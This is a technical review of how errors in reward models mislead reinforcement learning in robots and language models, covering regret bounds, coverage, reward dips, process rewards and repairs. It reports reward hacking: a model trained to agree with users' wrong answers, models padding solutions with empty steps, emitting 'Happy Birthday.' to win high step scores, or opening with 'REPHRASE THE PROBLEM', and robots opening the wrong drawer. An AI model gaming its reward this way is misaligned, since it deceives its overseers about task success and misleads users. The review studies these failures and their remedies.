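*Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that in language models, too, ensembles of reward models reduce the exploitation of errors but do not eliminate it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model was trained on school mathematics problems using scores from several evaluator models. Its accuracy rose at first, then fell while the ensemble's score continued to rise. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that training on a large enough ensemble gives the same result as training on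 the true reward, but only if the members' errors average out to zero.

### How a small error leads to a large loss

A reward model can have a tiny average error on its training data and still produce a very bad policy. Suppose a robot puts the plate in a rack in 99 of every 100 training attempts and drops it in a bin in the other one. The true reward is 0 for the rack and −1 for the bin. The reward model scores the rack correctly but gives the bin 0.5, so its average error is 1.5/100, or 0.015. An agent that maximises the predicted reward will put every plate in the bin. Its regret, the true reward it loses compared with the best policy, is 1. If the bin appears in only one of every 10,000 attempts, the average error falls to 0.00015, but the regret is still 1. The average error can be below any positive limit the designer sets if the mistake is rare enough in the training data.

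This happens because training the agent changes which situations occur. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite Fluri and colleagues among earlier researchers who traced the problem to this shift. Ackermann and colleagues add that even unlimited data from the first agent may not solve it. If the reward model cannot represent the true reward exactly, it learns the approximation that best fits the first agent's behaviour, which is generally not the best one for a later agent.

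A reward model can still fail even if it correlates well with the true reward. In an example from *Correlated Proxies* (2024), higher average speed goes with shorter commutes under ordinary driving, but a policy trained to maximise average speed does worse on the true reward than ordinary drivers do.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, prove a limit on regret that includes coverage. They consider agents that pay a penalty for departing from their original behaviour, and a number β that grows as the penalty weakens. By their formula, a robot that originally used the bin 1 per cent of the time would use it 6.9 per cent of the time with β = 4 and 99.6 per cent with β = 20. The limit is

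regret ≤ (β/2) × C × V

V is the variance of the reward model's error on the labelled data. C is the coverage factor, roughly the largest ratio of how often the trained agent produces an outcome to how often that outcome appears in the data. With β = 20, V is only 0.022, but C is about 100, so the limit is about 22. The limit is loose, since the actual regret, including the penalty, is about 1.2, but it shows why a low error is not enough when C is large. If the labelled data contained the rack and the bin equally often, C would be about 2, and half the labels would expose the mistake.

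Dandapanthula and colleagues tested this with a language model that answered trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong answer. The model originally agreed with the user 3.1 per cent of the time. Training it on a judge that rewarded agreement raised this to 37.7 per cent. They then corrected the judge's scores with 256 true labels. When they drew the labelled answers from the original model, 97 per cent were correct, and the trained model's error rate stayed above 33 per cent. When they chose the answers so that about half were wrong, the error rate fell to 2.1 per cent.

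### When guarantees return

The simplest guarantee requires the reward model's error to be at most δ in every state. The best policy under the predicted reward then has a regret of at most 2δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, this bound is 1.0, equal to the full reward for reaching the goal in the corridor described earlier.

An agent that treats uncertain scores pessimistically needs much less coverage. Suppose it must choose between a familiar route with an estimated return of 0.80, give or take 0.05, and an unfamiliar one with 0.95, give or take 0.60. It compares the lower limits, 0.75 and 0.35, and takes the familiar route even though the unfamiliar one has the higher estimate. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that such an agent can do about as well as any policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover other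 policies badly.

Similar guarantees hold for learning from preferences. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves one for a fixed set of comparisons that covers a good policy, and shows that some coverage condition of this kind is necessary. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives a guarantee that requires the data to cover only the good policy's individual states and actions, not its complete routes, so different clips can supply different parts of a route.

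Pessimism protects an agent from scores that are too high, but it can also deepen a dip in reward on the way to the goal. Its guarantee is only as good as the lower limit on the good policy's score, and that limit is low when the policy passes through unfamiliar states. If no labelled clip shows a robot letting go of a bad grip and then succeeding, a pessimistic score for letting go will be low, which further discourages the robot from doing so.

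## What does an agent do when its reward dips, stalls or peaks too early?

A robot that loses reward for letting go of a bad grip may still learn to let go, depending on how it explores and how far into the future it counts reward.

### Crossing a dip

Suppose a robot is holding a cup against a closed cupboard door, and its reward at each step is the reward model's score. Each step there scores 0.5. To put the cup on the shelf, the robot must back off and open the door, which takes three steps that score 0.2 each. Every step after that, with the cup on the shelf, scores 0.8.

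Policy-gradient methods, such as PPO, collect attempts with the current policy, then make an action more likely if it led to more reward than usual and less likely if it led to less. The agent explores only through the randomness of its policy. Suppose each of the three moves has a 10 per cent chance, and the robot otherwise returns to the door. Of every 100 attempts that begin the crossing, about 90 turn back after one step and lose 0.3 each, 9 turn back after two steps and lose 0.6 each, and one reaches the shelf. With 50 steps left in the episode, the successful attempt gains 13.2, but the other 99 lose 32.4 in total. Beginning to cross lowers the average return, so the update makes the first move less likely, and collecting more attempts doesn't change this. If each move had a 50 per cent chance, 25 of the 100 attempts would reach the shelf, and the robot would learn to cross with the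 same reward.

Value-learning methods, such as DQN, estimate the return from each action in each state. They can keep taking some actions at random and can reuse stored experience, so they get more out of a single lucky crossing. Each update passes the high value of the shelf one step further back along the route. With a discount factor of γ, staying at the door is worth 0.5/(1 − γ), while crossing is worth

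0.2(1 + γ + γ²) + 0.8γ³/(1 − γ)

Crossing the dip is worth more than returning to the door if the discount factor γ is above about 0.79. If the dip were ten steps long, γ would have to be above about 0.93. A learner whose γ is too low returns to the door even after it has found the shelf.

A planner uses a model of the world to compare sequences of actions before it acts, so it can find out what lies beyond the dip without losing any reward. In this example, it must add up the rewards over at least seven steps before crossing the dip gives the higher total. If it considers only the score of the final state, four steps are enough.

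Crossing the dip doesn't help if the reward model gives the highest score to the wrong outcome. Suppose it gives 0.9 to a cup left on top of the cupboard, and the robot can also put the cup there after three steps that score 0.2. The table shows where each learner leaves the cup, assuming the value learners have explored every route.

| Learner | Top of cupboard scores low | Top of cupboard scores 0.9 |
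|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, 10% chance of each move | At the door | At the door |
| Value learning, γ = 0.7 | At the door | At the door |
| Value learning, γ = 0.9 | On the shelf | On top of the cupboard |
| Planning ten steps ahead | On the shelf | On top of the cupboard |

The two learners that can cross the dip are also the ones that find the false peak.

### Stalling on a plateau

On a plateau, every action earns the same reward, so a policy-gradient update has only chance differences to reinforce. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares learning from a sparse reward to a random walk, which takes time proportional to the square of the distance it has to cover. A walk over 100 units takes about 10,000 steps, while four walks of 25 units take about 2,500 steps in total. The paper uses this to explain why rewards for subgoals speed up learning. Value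 learners also get no direction on a plateau until they have reached its edge, and planners get none unless their search extends past it. Language models can face the same problem when all their sampled answers get the same score.

If the reward on the plateau is positive, the agent may also have a reason to stay there. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had a language model write reward functions for PPO agents in small grid worlds. In a task where the agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, one function gave 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded only about 5 per cent of the time. Other functions for this task worked well, and average success rose from 2.3 per cent without them to 58.3 per cent with them. But in a task that required crossing a gap in lava, the written rewards lowered success from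 64.4 to 38.2 per cent.

### Traps in distance rewards

Trott and colleagues studied local peaks in tasks where an agent's reward depended on how close it was to the goal when the episode ended. In a two-dimensional maze, PPO agents always learned to go to a corridor near the goal and never reached the goal. In a U-shaped maze, a simulated four-legged robot got stuck at the wall between it and the goal.

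Agents can also get stuck when the best route has no dip. In another of their tasks, an agent moved around a 13-by-13 grid of pixels, all initially off, and switched pixels on or off to copy a picture. Its reward fell with the number of incorrect pixels. Every correct switch raised the reward, so an agent that made only correct switches would never see its reward fall. But an untrained agent switches pixels more or less at random, and if 10 of the 169 pixels should be on, its first switch is wrong 94 per cent of the time. PPO agents quickly learned not to switch any pixels and never made progress. In a similar building task in Minecraft, the agent stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes.

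Plotting the reward along the correct route would not have revealed this trap, because it depends on what the agent does while still unskilled. DQN gradually learned the pixel task, which is consistent with its ability to keep trying actions that look bad. But the comparison with PPO isn't quite fair, because DQN needed a reward at every step, while PPO received one only at the end.

Trott and colleagues helped PPO escape these traps by running attempts in pairs from the same start. Each attempt's reward is minus its final distance from the goal, plus its final distance from where the other attempt ended, with the total capped at zero. Reaching the goal still earns 1. If both attempts stop at a local peak three units from the goal, each gets −3. If one instead stops five units from the goal and four from the peak, it gets −1, so moving away from the peak raises its reward. The update usually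 leaves out the attempt that ended closer to the goal, unless that attempt succeeded. With this change, PPO reached the goal in all five runs in the two-dimensional maze and also learned the pixel task.

### Fast learning that levels off

A faulty progress reward can work well at first and then stop helping. In *SRPO*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to handle objects in simulation, giving one reward for each attempt. A success earned 1, while a failure earned between 0 and 1, with a higher reward the more closely it resembled successful attempts from the same batch.

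The experiments compared three ways of measuring resemblance: pixel features; ImageBind, a general-purpose network for images and other media; and a network trained on large amounts of video to represent how scenes change. The policy learned slowly with pixel features. It learned faster with ImageBind, but its success rate levelled off near 85 per cent. The video network gave better results than both. On a measure of how steadily the score rose during successful attempts, pixel features scored 0.498, ImageBind 0.837 and the video network 0.992.

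Fei and colleagues conclude that ImageBind's poorer estimates of progress kept the policy from learning more from its failures. Each attempt got only one reward, so a dip partway through could not have directly penalized a correct move. More likely, ImageBind ranked some failures wrongly. The update compares each attempt's reward with the batch average, so an undeserved high score makes the policy more likely to repeat a bad attempt. But the three measures also differed in how well they separated successes from failures, and no experiment isolated the cause of the plateau.

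### False rewards and missing rewards

A reward model can reward behaviour that doesn't carry out the instruction (a false positive) or withhold a reward the agent has earned (a false negative). Huang and colleagues argue that false positives do more harm. They trained PPO agents in Montezuma's Revenge, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft and a grid world. The agents had a list of written instructions, and a vision-language model added a reward when their behaviour resembled what the current instruction described.

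Across the three games, agents trained with vision-language rewards alone scored 41 or 49 per cent lower, depending on the reward model, than agents given only a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. Agents with neither scored 28 per cent lower than those with the bonus, so adding the vision-language rewards alone made performance worse. Agents with both scored 27 or 38 per cent lower than agents with the bonus alone. The model gave high scores to videos that showed only half of the task or the right actions in the wrong order. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents got rewards for falling off cliffs. In the Minecraft-like game, about 98 per cent of the model's positive judgements on test data were correct, but the agents trained on it still did badly.

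Huang and colleagues also built simulated reward models for three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge so they could separate the effects of different errors. All the agents below used PPO and received the bonus for unfamiliar states.

| Additional reward | Reached the exit |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| For each subgoal, in the right order | 100% |
| As above, plus small rewards near each subgoal | 73.3% |
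| For each subgoal, in any order | 16.7% |

Agents rewarded for completing subgoals in any order kept walking to the exit door without the key they needed to open it. Completing every subgoal would still have earned the most reward, but the door was a local maximum, and most of the agents stayed stuck there even with a bonus for exploring.

The first row represents a reward model that misses everything, and it did no harm. But these rewards were bonuses, so a missing one only left a plateau, which the agents could cross by exploring. If the agent's reward is the score itself, a score that is too low creates a dip that can trap the agent, as in the example of the robot at the cupboard. Another of their tests directly compared missing rewards with false ones, and the false ones did more harm. But that test either removed a given percentage of the subgoal rewards or added small rewards to the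 same percentage of the map, so there were probably many more false rewards than missing ones.

Requiring more confidence before giving a reward can reduce false positives. The vision-language model in *VLAW* (2026) too often answered "yes" when asked whether a robot had succeeded, so *VLAW* counts an attempt as a success only if the model's probability of "yes" is above 0.8. This substantially reduced false positives on 40 attempts that people had labelled. Huang and colleagues rewarded their agents only once per instruction, and only when the similarity score passed a high threshold. For one of their reward models, this raised the agents' score in the grid world from 12.4 to 31.2 but made little difference in Montezuma's Revenge. A stricter threshold also causes more false negatives, so the agent faces longer plateaus in its reward.

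### When success and failure rise together

Designers would notice most of these failures from a low success rate, but Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, found one that a rising success rate can hide. Their simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. They counted an attempt as a wrong-drawer failure if the robot failed the task and pulled the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further out.

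The robot first learned from demonstrations. The researchers then trained it with PPO for 5,040 attempts, using Robometer's estimate of the probability of success as the reward. Over five runs, success rose by an average of 10.2 percentage points, and wrong-drawer failures rose by 10.9. As a control, they trained five more policies on the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer was open. Success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error. Training with RoboReward-8B, another reward model, also increased both success and wrong-drawer failures.

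The researchers then used a real robot arm to test the starting policy and three policies from each kind of training, with 120 trials in each group. The table shows the results as percentages.

| Policy | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, real robot | Wrong drawer, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 17.2 | 14.1 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Trained on Robometer | 27.4 | 25.0 | 17.5 | 24.2 |
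| Trained on true completion | 31.1 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 10.0 |

On the real robot, training on Robometer led to 14.2 points more wrong-drawer failures than training on true completion, with a 95 per cent interval from about 4 to 25 points.

Robometer would have passed an ordinary accuracy test. On attempts by the starting policy, a random success outscored a random failure about 85 per cent of the time, but most of those failures involved little progress and were easy to recognise. A success outscored a wrong-drawer failure only about 54 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. The researchers also rescored recorded attempts with different instructions. Scores dropped to almost zero for "pick up the cup", but when the instruction named the top drawer, attempts that opened the middle drawer still scored higher. Robometer's scores reflected the kind of task but not which drawer the instruction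 named.

### Why the wrong drawer becomes more common

Training often includes a penalty for moving far from the starting policy. Under that penalty, the best policy gives each attempt a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(score/k), where k is the strength of the penalty. A smaller k means stronger optimisation.

Suppose 20 per cent of attempts succeed and score 0.9, 15 per cent open the wrong drawer and score 0.8, and the other 65 per cent fail and score 0.2. With k = 0.5, the weights are 6.05 for a success, 4.95 for the wrong drawer and 1.49 for other failures. After rescaling, successes make up about 41 per cent of attempts, wrong-drawer failures 25 per cent and other failures 33 per cent. Wrong-drawer failures have become more common along with successes, even though the reward model correctly scores successes highest.

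Luo and colleagues derive that, under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above that of the attempts it can replace. In the example, the wrong drawer scores 0.8, compared with an overall average of 0.43. In the real experiment, the starting policy's wrong-drawer failures averaged 0.61, compared with 0.64 for successes and 0.32 for all attempts.

Stronger optimisation makes the order of the top scores matter more. The next table uses the same starting shares and shows what happens if the wrong drawer scores slightly less or slightly more than a success.

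| Wrong-drawer score | k | Success | Wrong drawer | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.5 | 41% | 25% | 33% |
| 0.80 | 0.1 | 78% | 22% | under 1% |
| 0.80 | 0.02 | over 99% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 38% | 32% | 30% |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 45% | 55% | under 1% |
| 0.95 | 0.02 | 10% | 90% | under 1% |

If the wrong drawer scores 0.95, success rises from 20 to 45 per cent and then falls to 10, so a designer who stopped early would see only the improvement.

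Luo and colleagues also saw success fall in a simpler form of training, where the policy could only choose among 24 fixed sequences of random numbers, each leading to somewhat different behaviour. In one run with Robometer as the reward, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 attempts, while wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54. In another, successes fell from 10 to 4 and wrong-drawer failures rose from 14 to 53.

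The exponential formula only reweights attempts that the starting policy already makes. Training the whole network also creates new behaviour, so the formula is more reliable for the direction of a change than for the size of that change.

### Predicting and repairing the fault

The rule needs only scores from the starting policy, so Luo and colleagues could test it by making predictions before training. In a second simulated task, a robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block while another cube lay nearby. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so it could stack the wrong cube instead of the right one. Robometer gave higher scores when the robot took a cube from one of the two positions.

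In one of three arrangements, where a slightly different red cube lay in the favoured position, wrong stacks received an average reward of 0.67 and correct ones 0.55. The researchers therefore predicted that wrong stacks would increase in that arrangement, and after training they had risen from 20 to 69 per cent. In the other two arrangements, wrong stacks fell from 18 per cent to zero, and success reached 88 and 84 per cent. The rule's predictions were correct for all nine sets of training runs on the two tasks, and the researchers made seven of those predictions before training.

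To repair the reward, the researchers removed the credit for moving the wrong object. After each attempt, they copied the simulator's state, returned every object the instruction didn't name to its starting position, and rendered the images again. Robometer then scored the new images. An attempt that opened only the upper drawer now appeared to have achieved nothing, and the average score for wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19.

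This repair needs no human labels. In the drawer task, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.9, about the same changes as with the true measure of completion. On the real robot, the repaired policies succeeded in 18.3 per cent of trials and opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 per cent. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, success rose from 19 to 82 per cent and wrong stacks disappeared. Rendering the final state again without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from the reset.

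A simpler repair gave no reward whenever an unnamed object moved, but it failed in the drawer task because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers. Re-rendering requires a simulator, though the trained policy can then run on a real robot. It may also hide useful progress when the robot must first move an unnamed object, such as a box blocking the drawer.

### Do more capable agents fare better?

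Luo and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt as showing that more capable agents exploit faulty rewards more effectively. The robot at the cupboard shows why this is plausible, since the foresight that gets an agent past a dip in reward can also lead it to a false peak. More training has a similar effect. In Luo and colleagues' runs from a different starting policy, after 10, 20, 30 and 40 rounds of training on Robometer, wrong-drawer failures had risen by 0.7, 2.0, 2.7 and 3.8 points, and success by 1.1, 3.1, 6.2 and 8.4 points. However, these runs varied the length of training, not the policy's initial capability.

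The exponential formula suggests that a better starting policy can help. Suppose 80 per cent of attempts already succeed, 15 per cent open the wrong drawer and 5 per cent fail in other ways, with the original scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. The average score is 0.85, so the wrong drawer scores below average. With k = 0.5, its share falls from 15 to about 13 per cent instead of rising to 25. But if the wrong drawer scores 0.95, its share rises to about 17 per cent, and stronger optimisation raises it further. A more capable agent is therefore safer only if the reward model scores success higher than a mistake such as opening the wrong drawer. For attempts by the first starting policy, Robometer scored successes only slightly higher. For the other policy, it scored wrong-drawer failures higher, with an average of 0.70 compared with 0.63 for successes.

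## Do the step-by-step rewards used to train language models have the same fault?

A language model usually solves a problem in written steps, and a reward model can score each step much as it would score each position of a robot. These scores can also fall while the language model is making progress, and they can be high for steps that don't help solve the problem.

### Scoring answers and scoring steps

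An outcome reward model scores a finished answer. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained one in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* by having a language model answer each question 16 times and teaching a network to predict which answers were correct.

A process reward model scores every step, but the term is used for two kinds of model. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses it for a model that judges whether a step is correct, and notes that others use it for a model that estimates a step's value, meaning the chance of reaching a correct final answer from there. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) warns that the usual way of making cheap labels produces a model that estimates value when the goal was one that judges correctness.

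To make these labels, engineers take a solution up to some step, have a language model finish it N times, and count the K continuations that reach the correct answer. The label is K/N, or "correct" if K is high enough. Gao and colleagues used eight continuations and called a step correct if any of them succeeded. *SCAN* (2025) explains that such labels measure how well the model can finish the solution from that step, which may differ from whether the step is right. The labels are also noisy. If the model's real chance of success is 0.5, an estimate from eight continuations is typically off by about 0.18. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) addresses this by training on the counts instead of treating K/N as exact.

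### A correct step that lowers the score

Suppose a small language model has to work out how many matches a knockout tournament with 100 players needs. The usual method is to add up the matches in each round, 50 + 25 + 12 and so on, but mistakes are easy to make when a round has an odd number of players. The solution below counts the losers instead. Each score is the chance that the small model reaches the correct answer from that point, and the values are illustrative.

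| Step | Text | Score |
|---|---|---|
| – | The question alone | 0.50 |
| 1 | There are 100 players, and the loser of each match goes out. | 0.60 |
| 2 | Count the losers instead of adding up the rounds. | 0.40 |
| 3 | Everyone except the winner loses exactly once, so there are 99 losers. | 0.90 |
| 4 | Each match has one loser, so there are 99 matches. | 1.00 |

Step 1 only restates the question, but it makes the model more likely to use a helpful fact, so the score rises. Step 2 is the key idea, but it was rare in the small model's training data and the model often can't continue from it, so the score falls. A model that could use this method would score step 2 higher than step 1.

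A reward model that scores steps for correctness would rate all four near 1. That removes the dip, but the restatement then scores as high as the key idea.

### Four ways to turn step scores into a reward

The designer can reward the model with the sum of the step scores, the changes between them, the lowest score or only the final score. The next table compares these rewards for five attempts, without discounting. The first change is the first step's score minus the question's score of 0.50.

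| Attempt | Step scores | Sum | Changes | Minimum | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the losers | 0.60, 0.40, 0.90, 1.00 | 2.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| The same, with step 1 written four times | 0.60 four times, 0.40, 0.90, 1.00 | 4.70 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Add up the rounds correctly | 0.60, 0.70, 0.85, 1.00 | 3.15 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Write step 1 ten times, then a wrong answer | 0.60 ten times, 0.00 | 6.00 | −0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
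| Write step 1, then stop | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Padding raises a solution's score only when the step rewards are summed. Each repetition of step 1 then adds 0.60, so ten repetitions followed by a wrong answer score more than twice as high as the correct solution.

When the reward is the change in score, a repeated step earns nothing. The dip at step 2 subtracts 0.20, but the model gets it back at step 3, as it would with potential-based shaping.

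Using the minimum step score as the reward doesn't reward padding either, but the dip permanently lowers it. The solution that counts the losers therefore earns less than the one that adds up the rounds, and even less than stopping after step 1. The final score is unaffected by padding or dips, but it gives the model no guidance along the way.

### Padding in practice

Gao and colleagues saw the problem with the sum when they used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on mathematics problems. They rewarded the model for each step as well as for a correct final answer. The model learned to write many short steps that contributed nothing to the solution, some of them a single word or an emoji. These steps kept adding to the sum, which outweighed the reward for a correct answer. In one example, steps near the end scored only 0.12 to 0.20 each, but the total return was 146.42.

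One of the two remedies they tried, clipping, subtracts a threshold from each score and sets any positive result to zero, so a step is penalized if it scores below the threshold and otherwise earns nothing. With a threshold of 0.5, the key idea would be the only step in the tournament solution with a nonzero reward, which would be −0.10.

Their other remedy, called Delta, gives each step its own score minus the next step's score. The last step gets only the reward for a correct answer. The rewards from any earlier step onward therefore add up to that step's own score plus the reward for the answer, so later padding doesn't raise the total. In the tournament solution, the total without the reward for the answer is 0.60 from step 1 and 0.40 from step 2. The key idea still gets less credit than the restatement.

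The table shows accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, when the model always picks its most likely next word.

| Reward during training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 24.90% |
| Correct final answer only | 30.58% |
| With an outcome reward model | 30.57% |
| With summed step scores, after one pass through the data | 11.16% |
| With clipped step scores | 30.30% |
| With Delta | 30.68% |
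| With clipping and Delta | 31.44% |

The remedies prevented a large loss, but even together they improved the model's score by less than one point over learning from correct answers alone. Simpler remedies, such as a fixed penalty per step or dividing by the number of steps, may not stop the padding, because on artificially padded solutions they could still favour some kinds of repetition.

### Progress as someone else's chance of success

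Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, found a similar fault when they rewarded each step based on the chance of success after it. Their model learned to begin its answers with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". This step earned a positive reward even though it made no progress, and the model kept using it even though better solutions would have earned more.

They recommend rewarding each step by how much it changes the chance of success, which is the step's advantage. This chance should be measured for a separate model, which they call the prover, because a policy-gradient method already uses the advantages of the model being trained, and rewarding them again adds no new information.

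The prover must be neither too weak nor too strong, because if it almost always fails or almost always succeeds, a step barely changes its chance of success. One way to make a stronger prover is to let a model try K times and count a success if any attempt is correct. If its chance on one attempt is Q, its chance with K attempts is 1 − (1 − Q)ᴷ. Suppose a good step raises Q from 0.10 to 0.20. With four attempts, the prover's chance rises from 0.34 to 0.59, a gain of 0.25. With 32 attempts, it rises from 0.966 to 0.999, a gain of only 0.03.

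Setlur and colleagues trained versions of Google's Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Adding the prover's advantages to the outcome reward raised accuracy by more than 7 per cent over the outcome reward alone, and training needed about a sixth as many samples. The smaller model was the better prover for both sizes, even though the models being trained soon outperformed it.

The choice of prover also determines whether a dip appears. In the tournament example, a prover that can only add up rounds would penalize the key idea, while one that knows the method would reward it. In Setlur and colleagues' theory, the model improves more when the prover's advantages differ more between the steps the model might write, but less when the prover and the model disagree strongly about which steps are good.

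Rewarding changes in accuracy can also bring back the plateau that step rewards were supposed to remove. *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025) found that accuracy often stays the same over many steps, because it may take several steps together to reach a conclusion. Its method looks a limited number of steps ahead for a change and passes part of that reward back to the earlier step.

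### Rewarding the worst step

Engineers who use a process reward model to choose among finished solutions often rank each solution by its lowest step score. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) applies the same rule to training. Each step up to the worst one gets the worst step's score as its return, and later steps get zero. This keeps the return within the range of a single score, however long the solution is.

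In the tournament example, steps 1 and 2 would each get a reward of 0.40, and the two steps that finish the solution would get nothing. Cheng and colleagues' reward model is less likely to produce this dip, because they trained it on human judgements of whether each step was correct.

With the sum, training collapsed by step 25, and by step 80 the average score on five mathematics tests had fallen from 39.5 per cent before training to about 30 per cent. With the minimum, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's reported average rose to 49.3 per cent, although the five listed scores average 48.3. Rewarding only correct answers also gave 48.3 per cent, but the step rewards reached the same accuracy on one of the tests with about 30 per cent as many training steps.

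Using the minimum delayed exploitation of the reward model but didn't prevent it. From about step 270, the predicted reward rose while the number of correct answers fell sharply. The model had learned to write "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or nothing. The reward model gave these openings high scores because it processes text from left to right and had no information about whether a solution would follow. Stopping after step 1 of the tournament solution exploits the same weakness.

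Supplying correct answers for about 800 of the 8,000 training problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3 per cent. Nearly all of this gain came from one of the five tests, where accuracy rose from 60 to 82.5 per cent. On two other starting models, combining step rewards with correct answers beat step rewards alone by 2 and 3 points.

### An accurate score that teaches slowly

A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still give a language model very little to learn from. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces this to low reward variance, which means that the rewards differ little among the answers the language model is likely to give.

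The link to learning speed follows from the policy gradient, the direction in which training changes the model. Suppose the model gives answer i with probability πᵢ, and an adjustable number θᵢ controls that probability:

πᵢ = exp(θᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(θⱼ)

If answer i earns rᵢ, the average reward is J = Σᵢ πᵢrᵢ. Raising θᵢ makes answer i more likely and every other answer less likely, so J changes at the rate

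∂J/∂θᵢ = πᵢ(rᵢ − J)

An answer that earns exactly the average therefore produces no change. The squared length of the whole gradient is

Σᵢ πᵢ²(rᵢ − J)² ≤ Σᵢ πᵢ(rᵢ − J)² = variance of the reward

The inequality holds because a probability is never greater than 1, so πᵢ² is at most πᵢ. The gradient's length is therefore at most the standard deviation of the reward. If three equally likely answers have rewards of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, the gradient is 40 times smaller than if the rewards are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, although the ranking is the same.

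In a real language model, the answers share parameters, which adds a network-dependent factor to the gradient. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves that the expected gradient for a question still almost vanishes when the rewards for its answers have a small standard deviation, including under PPO. Razin and colleagues prove that as the reward variance shrinks, the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as variance^(−1/3). By this bound, cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times longer, other things being equal.

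Multiplying every reward by 40 would fix the example with three answers, but not a reward model that gives different scores to answers the language model never gives and almost equal scores to the answers it is likely to give. Razin and colleagues therefore put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them.

They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, on general instructions, using a high-quality reward model in place of the true reward. They also made a version of this reward that ranked answers the same way but had smaller differences between their scores. The table compares these two rewards with the learned reward models that had the highest and lowest variance.

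| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, highest variance | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Learned, lowest variance | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward with smaller differences | 0.111 | 100% |

Training on the perfectly accurate reward with small differences between its scores raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the data, one learned reward model worked better than the true reward. With longer training, gains from learned rewards levelled off sooner than gains from the true reward and could reverse.

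After one pass, the increase in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from only a few reward models. High variance doesn't help if the ranking is wrong. In another experiment, the reward model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but not in the true reward.

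These results concern rewards for whole answers, but the same problem can occur with scores for individual steps. If the score hardly differs between the steps a model is likely to write, the model is on a plateau, even if the score rises steadily through every solution.

### Rewards for agents that use tools

Some language models act as agents that search databases or book flights over many turns. An agent may have to undo an earlier mistake, just as a robot may have to let go of a bad grip. Kim, In and colleagues (2026) tested in *PAIR* whether a reward would detect such repairs. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from a language model's internal activity whether a turn was correct. In their test, one turn contained an error, and the next either built on it or corrected it.

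Probes that used the model's hidden states, its internal summary of the text so far, performed at or below chance. They tended to score turns that continued the error higher than turns that repaired it, so an agent trained on them would lose reward for correcting itself. Kim and colleagues conclude that these probes measure whether a turn fits the preceding text. A probe based on attention, which shows the parts of the text the model is drawing on, scored the repairs higher.

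PAIR combines the two kinds of information. Kim and colleagues used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task. These attempts tended to get similar raw scores, which left little to learn from, so the researchers rewarded each turn for how its score compared with the attempt's running average. The table gives success rates on two sets of tool-use tasks.

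| Reward | GTA | ToolBench |
|---|---|---|
| Final outcome only | 18.5% | 38.8% |
| Hidden-state probe | 13.7% | 38.4% |
| Another language model as judge | 23.9% | 42.0% |
| PAIR, raw score | 23.0% | 41.5% |
| PAIR, compared with running average | 24.9% | 45.0% |

On GTA, results varied by 4 to 6 points between runs, so the last three rows are too close to rank. The advantage on ToolBench is clearer.

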